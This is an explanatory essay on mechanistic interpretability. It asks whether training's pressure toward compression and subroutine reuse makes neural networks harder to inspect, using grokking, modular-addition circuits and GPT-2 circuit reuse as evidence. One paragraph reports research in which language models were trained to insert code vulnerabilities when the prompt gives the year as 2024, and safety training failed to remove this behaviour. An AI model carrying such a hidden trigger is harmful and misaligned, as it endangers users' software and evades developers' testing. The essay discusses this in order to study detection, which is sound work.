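# Compression and reuse of learned subroutines in neural networks, and why the results can be hard to inspect

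## Networks, circuits and the argument from compression to opacity

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

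Training can push a network to replace memorised answers with a general rule, to reuse one internal mechanism for many tasks, and to store many properties of the input in few dimensions. All three are compression in a loose sense, and they may help make networks capable. Researchers disagree about whether they also make networks harder for people to understand.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. The values the network computes along the way are called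 activations. They differ from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer has two modules, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each module computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then:

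h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added to it. A last step, the unembedding, turns that vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but the layers pass information to one another only through it.

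An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one. It then applies a linear function to the vectors at those positions and copies the weighted sum of the results into the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that these operations are separable, with one pair of matrices determining where the information comes from and another pair determining what the head copies.

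The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model with this ratio, the first 25 layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and they can affect the equally many neurons in the last 25 layers only through the residual stream.

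### Features, circuits and subroutines

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, if a network represents "this text is about a French landmark" as a direction, its activation vector has a large component along that direction when the text is about a French landmark and a small one otherwise. Adding or removing that component changes what the network does next. Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things it can refer to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the word to representations of concepts that humans can interpret. The drawback of this usage is that it rules out, by definition, features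 that people have no name for.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that look unrelated to an observer. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Researchers often define the behaviour by a set of prompts, and they count a circuit as found when it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. They do not usually claim to have found the smallest circuit that does so.

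A subroutine is a part of a network that computes the same function of its inputs whenever it is in use, whatever the task. Researchers identify a circuit by the behaviour it produces, but a subroutine by the function it computes. For example, a model might be able to complete both "The Colosseum is in" and the same sentence in Italian. These are two behaviours, and a researcher could trace a circuit for each. If both circuits use the same components to get from the landmark to the city, those components are a subroutine that the model reuses. If the model uses different components for each language, there is no reuse, but the answers are just as good, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the outputs alone.

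### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers tell them apart by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation switches off a component, typically by overwriting its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, to see how the output changes. Activation patching overwrites the activation with one copied from another run of the same network.

A small example based on the Colosseum prompt takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third repeats the second, but the researcher replaces the residual stream at one layer and one position with the vector saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", the copied vector carried enough information to produce the other answer in the new context. If nothing changes,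 the relevant information was somewhere else. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the change with a vector from layer 20 at the token "Tower". But when they translated the same vector directly into vocabulary, the closest token was "France", and "Paris" came third. Reading an activation directly and testing its effects can give somewhat different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on this prompt carry many pieces of information at once: that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component by zeroing it harms the answer if the component matters for any of these, whereas patching lets the researcher choose which one to test. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt locates where the model handles the language, and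 patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also warns that ablating with zeros or noise can push a model away from its natural range of activations, in which case the damage may reveal little about the component's normal role.

Patching can also mislead, because the result depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Copying activations from a prompt of random words into either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both are necessary. When activations are copied from the "Nobel Peace" prompt into the random one, the neuron alone restores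 the answer, but the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing from the prompt. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would therefore miss the head.

Redundancy also hides the importance of some components, because when researchers ablate certain attention heads, backup heads start doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Such results apply only to the prompts tested, so a component that is inactive on landmark prompts may be active on others.

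### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has the weights can run these experiments at will, and the weights fix the output for every possible input, so in one sense nothing about the network is hidden. But Sharkey and colleagues use a stricter standard for understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Running the network gives one output at a time and does not show what it would do on inputs nobody has tried.

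Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Although the weights fully specified it throughout, tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Researchers could later detect from the activations, with high accuracy, whether the trigger was active, but this required a targeted test by people who already knew what to look for.

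Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a network's weights to turning a compiled binary program back into readable source code. A binary contains every instruction but not the names and comments that made the source intelligible. Network weights are harder to read in at least one respect, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation matrix R, and every matrix W that reads from it by the inverse of R. Each layer now receives W R⁻¹ R h, which equals W h, as before. (Elhage and colleagues set aside the normalisation steps between layers, most of which they can fold into neighbouring matrices.) The network behaves exactly as it did, although almost all the numbers in the weight file have changed. There is therefore no point in asking what the 500th number in the residual stream means.

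Neurons are a more promising place to look, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives individual coordinates some significance. But many neurons are polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are too, and that some representations seem to span several layers. Layers are also doubtful units, because one can flatten a computation from many layers into fewer or spread it over more, as Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. The functional units of a trained network therefore need not match the components that engineers named when they designed the architecture.

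### The argument from compression to opacity

According to the argument tested here, this difficulty is systematic, and training itself tends to produce it. The version below is reconstructed from claims that appear separately in the literature, and a reader could accept some of the premises without the others.

1. Training favours solutions with short descriptions.
2. Short solutions use one subroutine for many tasks.
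3. The shared parts then carry quantities that match neither single neurons nor familiar concepts.
4. Present tools do not recover such parts completely.

Therefore, training tends to give networks shared internal parts that people cannot easily read.

Theory supports a weaker version of the first premise. The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as minimising the description length of a rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on the training data. The description length is fixed, while the number of correction bits grows with every example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude rule takes 100 bits to state and needs half a bit of correction per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and needs a tenth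 of a bit. On 1,000 examples the crude rule has the smaller total, at 600 bits against 1,100. On 10,000 examples the better rule does, at 2,000 bits against 5,100. More data therefore favours a more complex rule if the rule saves more bits in corrections than it takes to state. This qualification matters for language models because they train on enormous amounts of text. Marty and colleagues found that real networks followed the predicted sequence of solutions, but they tested this on modified images of handwritten digits, a very different setting from language modelling.

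The second premise has weaker support. Sharkey and colleagues mention a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning, that generalisation arises from shared computation, but it remains a hypothesis, and it concerns generalisation broadly rather than separate tasks. The logic also has a gap. A computer program gets shorter when it defines a function once and calls it from many places. A standard transformer cannot quite do this because each layer has its own weights, so it needs two copies of any operation it uses both early and late. The second copy would add little to an efficient description of the network, which could record that layer 30 repeats layer 5, but neither copy would be a shared part. Short descriptions therefore make reuse more likely but do not guarantee it. Some reuse also needs no pressure from training, because the architecture applies each layer's MLP at every token position.

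Premise 3 claims that internal quantities often fail to match single neurons and that they often fail to match familiar concepts. The first claim is well supported, but it does not establish the second, because a direction can run across thousands of neurons and still represent something ordinary. Refusal is a familiar concept, for example, and Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, though they caution that the model may represent refusal in other ways as well. Other examples give the second claim some support. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers did come to understand, but only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts with no natural human description, and they call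 the study of such concepts underexplored. The second claim is therefore a real possibility but has not yet been established.

The fourth premise is about tools rather than networks, and it is the easiest to defend. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, but they leave part of the activations unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits account for the choice of a single token and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. However, this premise describes current tools, and better ones could defeat the conclusion even if the first three premises were true.

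### The opposite view

The same first premise could also lead one to expect that compression makes networks easier to inspect, because it removes redundancy. On this view, a network that has replaced a thousand memorised answers with one rule contains one thing to understand instead of a thousand, and a subroutine that serves ten tasks needs only one explanation. Compression might also make ablation results easier to interpret, since there would be no backup components to compensate for the ones removed.

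Gauderis and colleagues argue that compressing a model while preserving its behaviour removes redundancy and isolates the core mechanisms. They also conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Much of their argument depends on this conjecture, and they acknowledge that a concise description may still be hard for a person to interpret. Their formal condition reflects this risk, since a compressed description improves an explanation only if it saves at least as much in length as it adds in difficulty of interpretation.

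In a post on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Nina argues that a compressed, modular representation of a network will be easier to interpret. She compares this to software, where a Python file is more readable than a compiled binary because good code consists of reusable functions with limited jobs and sensible names. But she also mentions minified JavaScript, which a program has shortened for faster delivery and which is very hard to read, so shortness alone evidently does not make code readable.

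Gauderis and colleagues, like Nina, have in mind an analyst who looks for a shorter account of a trained network. The argument from compression to opacity concerns the compression that happens during training, before the analyst starts. Both could be right. The more redundancy training has already removed, the less there is for the analyst to remove, and the more the outcome depends on whether the remaining parts make sense to a person.

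## Compression: when training replaces memorised answers with a rule

The argument's first premise is that training favours solutions with short descriptions. This is hard to test because researchers use "compression" to mean at least three things. A network may have learned a function that has a short description, such as "add the two numbers". Its weights may be small, or may act along only a few of the available directions. Or it may pack many features into few dimensions, which is called superposition and is a separate matter. A network that stores thousands of random answers in small weights is compressed in the second sense but not the first, because it has not learned a short rule.

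### Minimum description length

The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the first of these precise. Given some data D, it recommends the hypothesis H with the smallest total of

L(H) + L(D|H)

In Marty and colleagues' model of learning, L(H) is the description length of the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions on the data. If the hypothesis gives the correct answer a probability of p, the correction takes −log₂ p bits. This is zero if p is 1, one bit if p is one half, and about 6.8 bits if the hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over 113 possible answers.

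Most classifiers and language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples. Training therefore reduces L(D|H) directly, but cross-entropy has no term for L(H). If training also favours short hypotheses, that preference must come from something else, such as an added penalty on large weights or the path that gradient descent takes.

Memorising the data does not compress it. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out that a lookup table reduces L(D|H) to zero, but the table is as long as the answers it contains, so the total L(H) + L(D|H) stays the same. Their ideal measure of L(H) is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a random string of the same length has none much shorter than itself.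 No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compressing something gives an upper bound on it, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that reproduces the original.

### Addition modulo 113

Much of the detailed evidence comes from one small task. To add modulo 113, one adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. A full table of answers therefore takes roughly 87,000 bits. In Python the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters, or 72 bits. (This assumes a code that already includes Python. The interpreter itself is far longer than the table, so a description length means little until one has said which code it uses.)

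Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Based on its dimensions, the model has about 226,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up more than 7 million bits, over 80 times the size of the table, and this size stays the same throughout training. Any compression during training must therefore be a reduction in how much of the information in the weights affects the output.

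### How the transformer learned the rule

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. They kept training it even though almost no training error remained, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had earlier discovered this kind of delayed generalisation and named it grokking.

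By working backwards from the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotating them around a circle:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a gets the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. With k = 1, each number sits 1/113 of a turn beyond the previous one, so 113 lands back on 0.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of a and b using two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the position of a + b on the circle.
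3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network does all this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because a single frequency gives almost the same score to the correct answer and certain wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the correct answer 37 scores 1 at frequency 14, but 45 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 45 scores only −0.99. If the five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

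The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

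Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. For one of their measures, the excluded loss, they deleted the five frequencies and recorded the error on the training pairs. This deletion harms a network that relies on the rule much more than one that relies on memorised answers. They used the results to divide training into three phases. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so the network was moving over to the trigonometric circuit. In the final phase, cleanup, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped as the network lost its remaining memorised answers.

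The rule was therefore in place well before the network's answers showed it. But researchers need to know the rule to construct the measure that reveals this. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a transition will happen.

### Circuit efficiency

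Since the network already fitted the training pairs after memorising them, something other than accuracy must have favoured the rule. Nanda and colleagues had trained it with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, develop this into a theory. They write the total loss as

cross-entropy + α × ½(norm)²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores of correct answers grow, and larger scores normally require larger weights, so the two terms pull in opposite directions. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to reach a certain score and the general circuit needs a norm of 10. The penalties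 are then 200α and 50α, although both circuits fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other one.

This alone does not explain the delay. According to the theory, the general circuit also takes longer to learn. When both circuits developed at the same speed in a simulation, test performance improved from the start.

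Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit must change to accommodate nearly every new example, while a general circuit already gets new examples right. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same, and the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The comparison of description lengths has the same form, since the table grows with the data and the rule does not, but it is measured in bits instead of norm.

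Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on the same task. To study memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but networks that relied on the trigonometric rule did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. To test this, the researchers took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on only part of the data. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted. They call this ungrokking. It happened even though the smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted the rule. This suggests that training does not favour general rules as such, since the same task led to a rule or to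 memorisation depending on how many examples remained.

Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs did so, and one of them ended with 83% test accuracy.

Independent evidence also suggests that the size of the weights matters. Barez and colleagues report that controlling the weight norm at the start of training can induce or eliminate delayed generalisation, which also occurs outside arithmetic. However, other researchers have observed delayed generalisation without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and speculate that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

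### The clock and the pizza

A task can also have more than one compact solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms. One was the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock" because it adds angles. The clock requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that attention could no longer multiply, the network used a different algorithm, which they call the "pizza".

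The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. So do 10 and 6, whose midpoint lies in the direction of 8, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute.

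The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so it does not identify the sum. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

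Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention. Networks with strong attention learned the clock and those with weak attention learned the pizza, though wider networks needed stronger attention before they used the clock. Some networks may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and among transformers with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Nanda and colleagues had found some version of the trigonometric algorithm in every generalising network they trained with weight decay, so the variety evidently depends on the setup.

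All the successful networks compute the same function on every possible input, so its shortest description is the same for all of them. A researcher therefore cannot tell which mechanism a network uses just from knowing that it has learned a function with a short description. How different the mechanisms are depends partly on the level of description, since the clock and the pizza begin with the same circular embedding and produce similar scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that, at a more abstract level, the networks share a single algorithm.

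### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay favours small weights, which would support the first premise only if small weights went with short programs. The trigonometric network gives reason to doubt that they do. The shortest version of its program would use one frequency, which in exact arithmetic is enough to give the correct answer the highest score. But to turn the gap between 1 and 0.998 into a confident prediction, the network would have to multiply its scores by several thousand, which would take large weights. Using five frequencies makes the program longer but allows smaller weights.

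DeMoss and colleagues give a more general reason. The amount of information a weight can hold depends on its range divided by its precision. Weight decay reduces the range, but a network can still store detail in finer differences between small numbers, and their experiments indicate that networks do this.

The type of penalty matters too. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which also favours small weights, the network never learned the rule. It did learn the rule in some runs with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and does not penalise the weights. They tentatively suggest that the trigonometric algorithm spreads its computation across many neurons, which dropout encourages and the absolute-value penalty discourages.

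Their experiments with other moduli and amounts of data allow a rough comparison with description length. The table below gives the outcomes with weight decay at its original strength. The third column is the number of training pairs multiplied by the bits per answer.

| Modulus | Training pairs | Bits needed to store their answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 (30%) | 4,800 | Never generalised |
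| 113 | 2,554 (20%) | 17,000 | Did not generalise within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 3,831 (30%) | 26,000 | Generalised after a delay |
| 113 | 7,661 (60%) | 52,000 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 16,080 (10%) | 139,000 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 32,160 (20%) | 278,000 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 48,240 (30%) | 417,000 | Generalised immediately |

For any one modulus, the results fit a preference for short descriptions, since networks learn the rule once there is enough to memorise. With modulus 53, stronger weight decay also produced the rule, after a delay. But results across different moduli do not fit this preference. With modulus 401 and 10% of the pairs, the networks kept memorised answers that take 139,000 bits to store, whereas the network for modulus 113 replaced answers that take only 26,000 bits. The rule for 401 takes no more Python code to write than the rule for 113,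 so a learner that minimised description length would have replaced the larger set of answers too.

### Measurements of complexity during training

Researchers have also tried to measure a network's complexity directly. Compressing the raw weight file gives a poor estimate, because much of it is random noise left over from initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove detail from the weights for as long as the loss changes by less than a set tolerance, then compress what is left. On small arithmetic tasks such as modular multiplication, complexity rose while networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation (weight decay or a similar constraint), complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised.

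Other measures give broadly similar results. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) used the linear mapping number, which is related to the number of linear pieces in the network's function. This number fell as the network went from memorising to generalising, though on one logical task it rose again briefly after generalisation. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity dropped together when networks generalised on modular arithmetic. Evidence from outside arithmetic is more useful for assessing the general premise. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimated the algorithmic complexity of image classifiers and found that it fell during training but increased when a network began to overfit.

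The evidence for language models is less direct. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested how far various methods could compress Pythia, a family of open language models. It found that compressibility correlated closely with the local learning coefficient, a measure that is lower when the weights can vary more freely without raising the loss. The paper also proves that the coefficient appears in a two-part code for neural networks. These results support using the coefficient as a measure of complexity, but they do not establish that training produced a short program rather than a longer one.

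When complexity falls at the same time as a network starts to generalise, it is also unclear which causes which. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews several general-purpose measures and concludes that they can detect delayed generalisation but do not explain the delay. One of them needs separate tuning for each architecture.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested whether one kind of compression causes generalisation or results from it. The study measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses substantially (a matrix with k equally strong directions has an effective rank of k). All the transformers memorised the training data for addition modulo 97 within 250 steps. Those that generalised reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Whether a network generalised early or late, its rank fell most steeply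 about 900 steps after it reached that accuracy.

Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank from the beginning of training. If low rank caused generalisation, this should have made it happen sooner. Limiting the matrix that feeds the MLP never made generalisation happen earlier on average, even though every limit allowed the 13 directions that the final solution needed there. Limiting the embedding matrix prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that compression is a sign of delayed generalisation, not its cause. They intervened only on rank, so a preference for another kind of simplicity could still contribute.

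A small MLP in the same study shows even more clearly that a network can be compressed in one sense but not in others. It learned a function with a very short description, but its weights were neither small nor confined to a few directions. It generalised at about the same time with or without weight decay. Under the standard settings, its weights kept growing late in training, and it needed 122 to 127 of its 128 directions to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values.

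### The program-synthesis hypothesis

Some researchers generalise from cases like modular addition and propose that deep learning resembles program synthesis, a search through possible programs for a simple one that fits the data. The theoretical ideal for such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more initial weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out, and even approximations take exponential time. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent finds similar solutions by a very different method.

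Some of the evidence that training favours simple programs comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analysed, such as the modular addition transformer and image classifiers that recognise a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows. Such a preference would also explain why networks generalise. A network that learns to classify real photographs can also memorise the same photographs with random labels, so its size cannot explain why it generalises from the real labels. The real labels follow patterns that a fairly short program can capture, while the random labels do not. Proponents also point out that networks with different architectures often develop similar representations, as one might expect if only a few good programs existed.

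The hypothesis has gaps that its proponents acknowledge. One is that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. A definition based on outputs alone could not distinguish a complete lookup table from the trigonometric circuit, since both give the same answers to all 12,769 questions. It is also hard to divide the possible weights into regions, one for each program. If network A contains a subroutine that network B lacks, one can gradually change A's weights into B's. The outputs will change gradually too, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

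It is also unclear how gradient descent could favour short programs, or find them so much faster than an explicit search, because it follows the local slope of the loss and the loss does not include program length. The closest thing to a proof is a 2025 result by Musat, cited by Mehendale and Chopra, about norm rather than program length. It shows that, in the limit of small learning rates and weak weight decay, gradient descent goes on to minimise the norm among the solutions that fit the data perfectly. The result does not cover Mehendale and Chopra's own MLP, which was trained outside that limit.

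Varma and colleagues explain that their theory needs two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. But they expect tasks such as language modelling to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Memorisation also depends on how often the training data repeats. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on freshly generated five-digit sums, so that it almost never saw the same pair twice, training and test loss fell together, whereas a network restricted to 700 examples memorised them first. A language model that sees most of its text only a few times may therefore learn many rules without a long phase of memorisation.

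Proponents of program synthesis reply that the internals of large networks may look disorderly because researchers examine them at the wrong level. Someone who probed the individual transistors of a games console would also struggle to find the program it was running. This is a fair point about the limits of the tools, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure to find a program could mean that the program is well hidden. It also implies that even simple programs may be hard to read. If large networks contain programs that nobody can yet recognise, the hypothesis supports the view that compression makes networks opaque at least as much as it supports the opposite view.

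## Reuse: when one subroutine serves many tasks

The second premise of the argument is that short solutions use one subroutine for many tasks. The modular addition networks can't provide evidence about this, because each performs only one task. The evidence has to come from networks that perform several, and much of it can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Three tests for reuse

Researchers usually look for reuse by measuring overlap. They find the circuits for two tasks and count the components that appear in both. But two circuits can have components in common for other reasons, so a convincing case for reuse should pass three tests:

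1. Same function: the part computes the same function of its inputs in each task.
2. Dependence: each task gets worse when researchers ablate the part.
3. Interchange: when researchers copy the part's activity from one task into the other, the output changes in the way the shared function predicts.

If a model uses the same part in English and Italian to work out which city the Colosseum is in, ablating that part should make both answers worse. Copying the part's activity from an English prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Italian prompt about the Colosseum should also make the model answer "Parigi", the Italian for Paris. If it answers "Paris" instead, the part carries the language as well as the city, and its function is narrower than it seemed.

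If the same-function test is taken literally, every component passes it, because a component's weights are fixed and the same input vector always gives the same output. The test is informative only if someone describes the function in terms of the task, and the result then depends on the wording. A component that copies names in one task and colours in another passes if we describe its function as "copy the selected word", but fails if we describe it as "copy a name".

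Modularity is different from reuse. A model with one part for English landmarks and another for Italian ones would be modular, because the parts handle different inputs, but it would contain the landmark-to-city step twice. Lepori and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks often solve compositional tasks with separate subnetworks, and that removing one can leave the others working. This is evidence of modularity, but it doesn't show whether a second task would use the same subnetworks.

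### When sharing is cheaper than copying

Suppose a subroutine takes c bits to specify and k tasks need it. Giving each task its own copy costs kc. A shared part costs c only once, but each task then needs extra machinery to deliver its inputs in the format the part accepts and to make use of the result. If this routing costs r per task, sharing is cheaper when

c + kr < kc, or equivalently r < c(k − 1)/k

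Suppose a subroutine takes 1,000 bits. Sharing it between two tasks saves bits if the routing takes fewer than 500 bits per task, and sharing it between ten tasks saves bits if the routing takes fewer than 900. The limit never rises above the subroutine's own size, c, because a task whose own copy would take fewer bits than the connection should have its own copy. Large subroutines with simple inputs and outputs are therefore the best candidates for reuse, and we should expect a network to duplicate small operations even under strong pressure to be compact.

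The formula counts every copy in full, so c and r are closer to measures of network capacity than of shortest description length, which a second copy would increase only a little. It also assumes that the shared part can be used for every task, which is often impossible in a standard transformer when different tasks require it at different depths.

### Names and colours in GPT-2

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards, on two tasks that look unrelated.

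In the name task, the model reads a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Other researchers had already found a circuit for this in a smaller version of GPT-2, and Merullo and colleagues found it again in the medium one. Some attention heads respond to the repetition of "Tom". Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it stops a group of mover heads from attending to "Tom". The mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the prediction, so they copy "Anna". A negative mover head lowers the score of the word it attends to, in this case "Tom".

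In the colour task, the model reads a list of three coloured objects and a question about one of them, such as "What color is the pencil?" The repeated word here is "pencil". Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers bring information about the object to the end of the prompt, and mover heads then copy one of the colours.

The researchers found the circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that limits the effect of a copied activation to chosen routes through the network. The two circuits together contain 32 attention heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. They differ mainly in the middle step, where the name task uses three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the colour task uses three content gatherers. If the number of heads is a crude measure of size, two separate copies of the shared part would take 50 heads, while the shared part and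 all seven task-specific heads take 32. Sharing uses fewer heads here even if all seven count as routing, which overstates r because separate circuits would also need some of them.

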